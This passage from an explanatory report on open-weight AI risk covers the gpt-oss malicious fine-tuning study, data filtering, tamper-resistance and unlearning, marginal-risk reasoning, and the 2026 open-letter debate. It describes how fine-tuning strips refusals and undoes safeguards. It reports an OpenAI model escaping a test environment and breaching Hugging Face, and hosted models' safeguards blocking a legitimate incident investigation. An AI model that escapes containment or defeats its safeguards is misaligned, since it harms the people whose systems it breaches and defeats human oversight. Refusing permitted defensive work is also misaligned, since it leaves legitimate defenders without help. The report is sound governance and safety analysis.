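| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, about level with the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
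| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing mistakes in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Below o3, clearly above the other open models |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the modified model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The model's hacking ability improved much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional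 set.

Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. It had already been trained extensively in these general skills, so a little more training on hacking didn't fix the problem. The best open models may now be different. By mid-2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally finish a long simulated attack, and a model that can already sustain such an operation may gain more from specialised training.

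### What the gpt-oss study cannot show

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a capable attacker using these methods in 2025 would probably not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than models people could already use. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look worse than it should, which errs on the side of caution.

Other errors make the tests underestimate what a modified model could do. OpenAI's training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Its agent software was basic, and it did not try training the model on the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also tested a near-final version of the model, but say its capabilities were similar to those of the released one.

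There is a good deal of statistical noise as well. OpenAI tested the models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. If we treat these as a random sample of possible questions, the 95% margin on a score near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 52) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. Using the same questions for every model cancels some of this, and OpenAI did find a statistically significant lead over the other open models. But small differences between scores mean little. Most of the biology questions are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so nobody knows exactly how a few extra points translate into help for a real attacker.

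METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. It had good reason to concentrate on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. After METR asked for further checks, OpenAI reran ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It also added training data closer to the test. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR counts eight as implemented and one as partially addressed.

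OpenAI only partly met the request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so METR could not check whether the model was well below the thresholds or only just under them.

The review was also limited in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one passage about an earlier draft. The threat model left out attackers with more resources, and cases such as a biology start-up heavily retraining the model for legitimate work and then publishing the new weights.

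None of this makes the release look reckless, but OpenAI's case for it depended on the model being too weak to add much danger even after modification. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists gpt-oss as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High". A developer of such a model would need to build safeguards that survive modification or keep the weights private.

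### How many developers test this way

Few developers test what their models could do after modification, judging by *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The review, published in May by the research organisation RAND, covers 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" (PE) approaches that do. Only one family met the full set from PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

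Most families met none of the four criteria, which is more telling than the fact that only one met them all. If developers were trying to test for modification and failing at the hardest part, many of them would have met one or two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the same work to support its statement that testing under malicious fine-tuning is uncommon. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

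The count does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Some may be too weak to need much testing, and some developers may have run tests that they never published. The count also stops before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, and some developers' approaches seem to have changed since then. Meta's framework now includes malicious fine-tuning for open releases. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but a later framework that its staff wrote with Concordia AI says worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning should be "a necessary step for open-weight release". Published results for the next GLM model would show whether Z.ai does this testing.

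### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training makes a model less likely to provide dangerous information but leaves most of that information in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If developers remove the dangerous material from the data before training, the attacker has to train the model on the subject, which takes relevant data and expertise as well as computing time.

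The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A quick search for suspicious terms covered every document, and a slower classifier then checked the ones it flagged. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

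The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They showed no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes filtering as over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. Much of the enthusiasm for filtering comes from those who took part in the experiments, including the institute, but the institute also reports that Anthropic found filtering could reduce harmful capabilities and preserve useful ones.

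This result may not hold for a frontier model such as GLM-5.2, which has over 100 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

Filtering tests also need to account for the attacker's budget. By the earlier formula, training GLM-5.2 on 300 million tokens would take about 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 100 hours, or a few hundred dollars of rented time. A model this large needs many chips at once and uses them less efficiently, but even if the true cost were 100 times higher, it would be far below the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study. Finding enough good text on the subject might be harder than paying for the chips. A filtering test that stops at 300 million tokens therefore provides little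 evidence about an attacker who has ten times as many.

Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material when it was in the prompt or came from a search tool. OpenAI attributes most of its modified model's gains in biology to removing refusals and giving it a browser, so a developer that tests a filtered model without a browser may find a weakness that any attacker can correct by adding one.

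OpenAI's own filtering of gpt-oss's training data seems to have achieved little. The company reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut biology data in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology, perhaps because the remaining text was enough to learn the same facts. OpenAI suggests a more reassuring interpretation, that an attacker might also gain little by putting the missing text back.

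Casper and colleagues (2026) try to explain the mixed results. Filtering seems to work when developers remove material about a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro got high cyber scores even though Moonshot cut back its hacking data, which suggests that general programming skill may make up for much of what a filter removes.

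A developer that filters its training data may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and may then have to retrain from scratch. Tse and colleagues mention recent attempts to train selected capabilities into separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the download. If this worked at scale, the developer could keep the dangerous knowledge available to vetted users of its hosted service, which filtering does not allow. So far researchers have shown this only in small models.

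### Training a model to resist tampering

With tamper-resistant training, the developer leaves the original data alone and tries to make the finished model hard to modify for harmful purposes. In one common approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. Simplified, it looks for weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) − λ × (average of L_harm(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a)

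Here L_keep is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and L_harm is its error on dangerous tasks after an attack. λ sets how much weight the developer gives to resistance relative to usefulness. A successful defence leaves the model good at ordinary tasks and still bad at dangerous ones after someone has tried to train it to do them.

The formula averages only over attacks that the developer simulated, but a real attacker can train for longer, use different data or change the settings. Simulating long attacks takes a lot of computation because the developer has to repeat them throughout training. This limits how many steps the developer can simulate, and the defence may collapse when an attacker trains for longer than that.

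A related method, unlearning, trains a model to lose knowledge it already has. Tse and colleagues report that such techniques tend to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. In one case, researchers undid the effect of leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. Those examples could not have taught the knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

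Estimates of how long these defences last vary. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that dozens of examples and a few minutes were enough to undo current methods, and Casper's talk puts the figure at dozens of training steps. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, citing an earlier version of Casper and colleagues' paper, gives a limit of several hundred steps for the best unlearning methods. These estimates are compatible, because a step can use many examples and the Singapore Consensus figure covers only the best methods. All are far below the 10,000 steps that the filtered models withstood, though steps in different experiments are not exactly comparable.

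Among the attackers in the table above, having to run several hundred training steps might deter an ordinary user who has never trained a model, but it would hardly slow a skilled developer with one server. Once that developer publishes the modified model, the ordinary user can download it too.

Researchers have no standard test of whether a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. They use different attacks, datasets and settings, which makes it hard to tell whether a new defence is stronger or was just tested against a weaker attack. Tse and colleagues warn that existing evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Some researchers are working on encrypted weights that would run only after an authorised party unlocked them, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model.

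Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so safeguards can at most make an attack harder. That is a reasonable aim, but current tamper-resistant training doesn't make attacks hard enough to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Filtering the training data comes closer, at least in biology, but developers have to do it before they have a finished model to test.

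### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer might be a government institute, an outside auditor or the developer's own safety board. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the model one of the two most important measures for open-weight releases, along with careful choice of training data. Before accepting that a developer has tested a model adequately, the reviewer should ask for at least the following:

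- The description of the attacker and the results that would block release, with evidence that the developer wrote both down before testing. METR had to judge OpenAI's work without seeing the thresholds.
- Scores for the model as shipped, after removal of its refusals, and after training for the dangerous skill. Without the middle score it is hard to tell whether a low result came from refusal or from lack of ability.
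- Graphs of performance against training time and number of attempts. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, they have not found the worst case.
- The tools that the model had during testing. A biology test without a web browser, or a hacking test with poor agent software, describes an attacker who doesn't exist.
- The treatment of the comparison models, and the margins of error on every score.
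- For a filtered model, results with the missing information in the prompt and after fine-tuning on as much relevant text as the chosen attacker could obtain.
- For a tamper-resistant model, results from attacks that the developer did not use in training, preferably by people who did not build the defence.
- A statement from any outside reviewers of what they could and couldn't examine, how long they had, and whether they could modify the weights themselves.
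- The exact version tested and any changes since. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again after a material change in the training data, later training, tools or kind of release, so results for a hosted model should not carry over to a download without new work.

Some of this information is too sensitive to publish, particularly the details of the modifications. But a developer that has run the test properly will already have nearly all of it and can show it to a reviewer in confidence. If the developer refuses, the reviewer should treat the worst case as unknown.

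## Judging whether a release adds too much risk

Worst-case tests show what an attacker could get out of a model's weights. A developer deciding on a release also needs to know how much more likely serious harm becomes once the weights are public. This increase is the marginal risk. For one specified harm over one specified period,

marginal risk = P(harm if the developer publishes the weights) − P(harm if it does not)

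The probability of harm without the release is rarely zero, because criminals broke into hospital networks and a few groups tried to make biological weapons long before language models existed. It also changes over time, as other developers publish models and defenders improve. A release can even reduce the risk of harm if public weights help defenders more than attackers.

### Estimating the added risk

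Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the standard approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of them had already made the basic argument in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They adapted the method from threat modelling in computer security, and it has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and by what route.
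2. Estimate the existing risk without the release.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds something. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia does not.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to put numbers on these steps, which Kapoor and colleagues did not do. Analysts break the attack into stages and use historical rates, incident reports and expert review to estimate the probability of each stage if AI is not used in the attack. They then estimate how much AI would change each probability.

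Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack and each has a 0.05% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰, or about 1.0%. If public weights raise each group's chance to 0.08%, that chance rises to about 1.6%, so the marginal risk is 0.6 percentage points a year. A release could also encourage more groups to try.

One could describe the same change as a 60% increase, which sounds much worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

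The inputs to a risk estimate are its weakest part. Tests on a modified model can help estimate each group's chance of success, but not how many groups there are or how often they try. For rare catastrophes, there is hardly any history to work from. An honest estimate will therefore usually be a wide range. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

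### What the method has shown so far

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that these studies might still be right, even though they didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

In their own assessments, they also judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models to find and fix flaws first. Keeping the models closed might not have prevented much misuse either, since a request to find a bug looks the same whoever sends it. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share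 the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill. Such models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already used them to cause harm.

The 2024 judgement about security flaws is no longer reliable. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to find such flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By June 2026, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the open model GLM-5.2 about level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This does not prove that the marginal risk is now high, because defenders can download GLM-5.2 too.

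Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for harms that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

The idea still spread quickly. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of scientists, described a "high-level consensus" that decisions about openness should depend on marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave more weight to the comparison with existing models for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, reported that its open-weight model Inkling, released in July 2026, did not materially increase dangerous capability beyond that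 of existing open models.

In 2024 the method mainly exposed gaps in other people's warnings. Developers now use it to justify their own releases, so the choice of baseline matters much more. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant.

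### Illustration 1: a similar model in four months

Take the invented figure of 0.6 percentage points a year, and suppose that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in four months whatever the developer does. If the developer withholds its weights, it delays attackers by only four months. Over the year, the release therefore adds

0.6 × 4/12 = 0.2 percentage points

Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, which gives a company at the closed frontier a rough idea of when an open rival might appear. Even a four-month delay may be worthwhile, because software companies can fix many flaws in that time, though it is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

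The result depends heavily on what the rival does. If there is only an even chance that it publishes in four months, and otherwise nobody publishes such a model within the year, the expected addition is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 points, twice the figure when the rival is certain to publish. The calculation also holds only if the rival makes its weights public, because a hosted model with the same abilities gives an attacker a poor substitute if its safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do.

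A worse problem arises when rivals make this calculation about each other. Suppose two developers plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can correctly say that its release adds almost nothing, yet together they add the full 0.6 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take competitors' expected models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

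A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* (2026) objects to making marginal risk an institutional standard, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. That seems too strong, since a developer has good reason to ask whether holding back would achieve anything. But the right comparison depends on who is deciding. A developer can control only its own release, while a regulator with power over both developers could prevent both releases and so should count the full 0.6 points.

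### Illustration 2: twenty small increases

Now suppose the annual risk of some harm is 1%, and that 20 successive releases each raise it by a twentieth of its current level. After the last one it is

1% × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65%

The first release adds 0.05 percentage points and the twentieth about 0.13, so no single release looks alarming. But together, the twenty releases raise the chance of the harm occurring at least once in a decade from about 10% to about 24%.

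The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this problem, noting that increases in risk "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk", even if each release seems acceptable. The cause is the shifting baseline that Özcan and colleagues criticised OpenAI for using. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Twenty releases is a realistic number. RAND's review counted 37 families of open-weight models in 16 months, though most of them probably added little or nothing to the worst risks.

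Some companies have put a form of this reasoning into their safety rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes provisions that allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment. These provisions also cover hosted models, but a company can restore the safeguards on those if the competitor strengthens its own.

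Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "slippery slope" to decide on each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. The obvious remedy is to add a second, fixed baseline. If the annual risk in the illustration may never exceed 1.5%, the eighth release passes at 1.48% and the ninth fails at 1.55%.

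Under a fixed limit, the ninth developer has to withhold a model that is barely more dangerous than the eighth developer's, even though attackers can go on using the eighth's. A fixed limit therefore makes most sense as a rule for all developers, set early enough for them to anticipate it. A single developer can still report both how much its model adds to today's risk and how much risk has been added in total since a fixed date, so that others notice when the total is getting too high.

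If defences improve enough to cut the risk by 3% after each release, the total risk after twenty releases is about 1.44% instead of 2.65%.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the fullest attempt so far to turn these considerations into a procedure for open weights. The procedure, by Tse and colleagues, covers misuse and accidents involving models close to the frontier. They left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it more likely. Their "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) come from a more general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

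A developer using the framework considers four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment (E): where and how people will use the model, and what oversight there is.
- Threat source (T): who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and flaws in the model.
- Enabling capability (C): the abilities that make a harmful act possible, especially any that attackers currently lack.
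- Societal resilience (R): how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

E, T and C together determine how much risk a release creates, and R determines how much of that risk society can absorb. The release crosses a threshold when E, T and C "outpace what R can absorb".

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing each threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Publishing the weights removes the controls around a hosted model, which makes the deployment environment (E) more permissive. It also makes the model available to every kind of attacker, which increases the threat (T). The developer should measure capability (C) by what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do through fine-tuning.

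The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects through the feedback available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict the release or carry it out in stages |
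| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, only others, such as hosting platforms and defenders, can still take measures.

The framework also sets how much testing a model needs by comparing it with closed models. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only light ones. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but the frontier is a moving baseline too, so in a few years a model that needs only light checks may be more dangerous than today's best. Tse and colleagues are aware of the problem, since they repeat the warning about compounding and tell developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change. They do not say how often, or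 how much accumulated risk should stop a release.

Most of the other judgements have no numbers either. Tse and colleagues recommend "holistic judgment" but give no scale for the four dimensions and no rule for combining them. They argue that the capability threshold should be lower for open weights, but they don't say how much lower. They also don't give a probability of harm that separates green from yellow.

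Suppose a fine-tuned model beats human experts at laboratory troubleshooting, and an existing open model does almost as well. One team might put the fine-tuned model in the yellow zone because it adds little to what is already available, and another might put it in the red zone because of what it can do. Both could reasonably claim to have followed the framework.

Societal resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on the "receiving society", but weights published in Beijing are available in every country within hours. For a harm that spreads, such as an epidemic, the resilience of the least prepared country probably matters more than that of the developer's country.

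Other developers are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives every company it assessed less than 25% for defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders can verify. Z.ai has a commercial interest in a flexible framework that leaves it room to release its models. Still, it has now endorsed a document under which some models should not be released, and outsiders can ask which zone it chose for the next GLM model and why.

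### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 brought the disagreement about open weights into American politics. US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026).

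Much of the letter concerns competition, prices and customers' control over their data. On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against a ban mainly because defenders need models comparable to those of attackers who use advanced AI, and because closed models are not safe by default. Outsiders can breach or misuse closed models, and may be unable to see when they fail. The signatories add that a few dominant closed models would be single points of failure. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

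Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He did not think that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He was more concerned that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful models, whether or not they published them. To address misuse, he proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

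Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it "at least as likely" that the opposite would be true. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

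The letter's signatories are a little more careful than this suggests, since they write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they state flatly that open models broaden defensive capability, and they offer no evidence about how much attackers gain. Amodei's biology example is a good answer to them. The demand for demonstrated harm is also hard to defend when nobody can reverse a release, because the weights will have already spread by the time the harm occurs.

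Some of Amodei's critics pointed to Anthropic's financial interest. The Next Web reports one critic's complaint that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. It also reports a remark by Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, that the missing signatures were more interesting than the ones on the letter. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but so do the companies that signed, many of which sell chips, host open models or build products on them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

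Others objected to the remedy. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the more substantial point that closed models' guardrails weaken security when they stop defenders from finding and fixing flaws.

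A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) set out the disagreement more clearly than either side did in July. It argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. Part of its case was that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is much harder to maintain now that open models can sometimes complete long simulated attacks. The argument about the burden of proof remains, because the two sides disagree about whether a developer should wait or publish when nobody can estimate the marginal risk.

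The two sides are closer on testing. The AI Frontiers article accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also calls for thorough testing, as well as staged releases and support for defenders. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases its own weights, published it four days after Amodei's reply.

Agreeing to test a model does not settle what result should prevent its release, and Amodei does not propose a baseline or a limit. Testing the model alone also cannot answer his question about attackers and defenders, because the answer depends partly on how fast people can patch software or make vaccines. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. If American developers had to withhold a model that a Chinese company would publish four months later, as in the first illustration,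 the rule would mostly provide a four-month delay.

### What the Hugging Face breach adds

The best-known evidence that open weights help defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent broke in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened.

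Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

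On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models, which had escaped from a test environment, had caused the breach at Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). This supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail dangerously, because keeping the weights private did not prevent the breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

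The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defenders during a real attack, and that a good open model can get them working again. It does not show how often this happens, or whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. GLM-5.2 was also available to attackers, and CAISI had found that it would build exploits. Hugging Face has experts and powerful computers, which most victims lack. Its business is hosting open models, and it signed the letter, although its disclosure is restrained and says that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

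The defensive benefits of a release, like its risks, need to be compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. With a similar arrangement for investigating incidents, Hugging Face might have got equally good help without anyone publishing weights, though it would have had to send the attack data to another company. An older open model might also have been good enough, since sorting through a log is probably easier than building an exploit. The breach is therefore stronger evidence for having some capable open model available than for releasing the newest one. Rerunning the same analysis with an older model would show how much GLM-5.2 added.

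## Choosing how and when to publish the weights

A developer that cannot tell whether a release adds too much risk can delay publication, share the weights only with people it has vetted, sell the model as a hosted service, or publish a weaker version.

| Option | What it prevents | Main cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate publication | Only what the safeguards in the weights can stop | Defenders get no head start | Someone finds a serious problem after the first downloads |
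| Staged release | Misuse of the weights during the delay | Users wait, and a rival may publish first | The delay is too short to fix much, or a partner leaks the weights |
| Download for approved users | Easy access for strangers | Staff have to check applicants and will turn away some good researchers | One approved user shares a copy |
| Hosted access only | Malicious fine-tuning and unmonitored use | Customers give up privacy and local control | Users get round the safeguards, a thief copies the weights, or a rival publishes a similar model |
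| Smaller or filtered version | Access to the full model's most dangerous skills | The public gets a less useful model | The weaker model is still dangerous, or attackers restore what the developer removed |
| No release | Misuse by outside users | Nobody outside benefits, and the developer earns nothing | Theft, or an accident during the developer's own tests |

It is usually sensible to publish a model immediately if it is much less capable than the best public ones, because a delay would protect hardly anyone. Even withholding a model completely leaves some risk. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

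### GPT-2 and staged release

The early precedent for staged release is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it let a few university groups study the full model and looked for signs of misuse, but by November it had found no strong evidence of any.

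The delay kept the capability scarce only briefly. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published a model of the same size, which they had trained themselves for roughly $50,000 of computing time. Still, OpenAI could learn from each release before making the next, which is the main point of releasing in stages.

Developers now usually stage a release by type of access, starting with selected partners, then customers of the hosted service, and then anyone who wants the weights. The early stages give a developer evidence about attempted misuse, but almost all the irreversible risk comes with the last one. With GPT-2, OpenAI could see what people did with the public weights of a smaller version before it published a larger one. Developers learn much less from a hosted trial about what people will do once they can fine-tune the model.

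### Approved downloads and leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the model. The French developer Mistral had a similar problem in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked a watermarked copy of one of its models. A watermark can help a developer find out who leaked a model, but the developer still can't get the weights back.

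The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who hold a copy of the weights. If each holder independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking them (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for 20 holders and 86% for 1,000. An approval process that admits thousands of researchers will therefore slow the spread of the weights and record who received them, but it probably won't provide lasting control.

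Sharing weights with a few government testers or security firms is much safer than publishing them. A developer can also let partners use the model on the developer's own servers. The partners then have no file to leak, but they can modify the model only in the ways the developer allows.

### Hosted access and its limits

When a developer offers only hosted access to a model, both the developer and the government can still reverse their decisions about who may use it. In June 2026, Anthropic took its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline within hours, in a dispute with the US government over how serious a jailbreak was. About two weeks later, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The shutdown also cut customers off from a service they may have relied on, over a dispute they had no part in.

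Z.ai published GLM-5.2 during those same weeks, and no government could have switched that model off. GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but it was a long way behind Anthropic's restricted models at building working attacks, which is harder. Restricting Mythos therefore still denied attackers some help with building attacks, at least until August. SecureWorld goes a little too far when it treats GLM-5.2's release as a challenge to the whole policy of restricting Mythos because the two models were equally good at finding bugs.

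### What licences can enforce

A licence sets the terms on which someone may use a model. If a user breaks them, the developer can revoke permission and sue. This works reasonably well against companies with a public name, a legal department and something to lose. But a licence does not physically prevent any use, and the developer can act only after learning of a breach, which is unlikely when someone runs a private copy on a private server. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training process produces them rather than a person.

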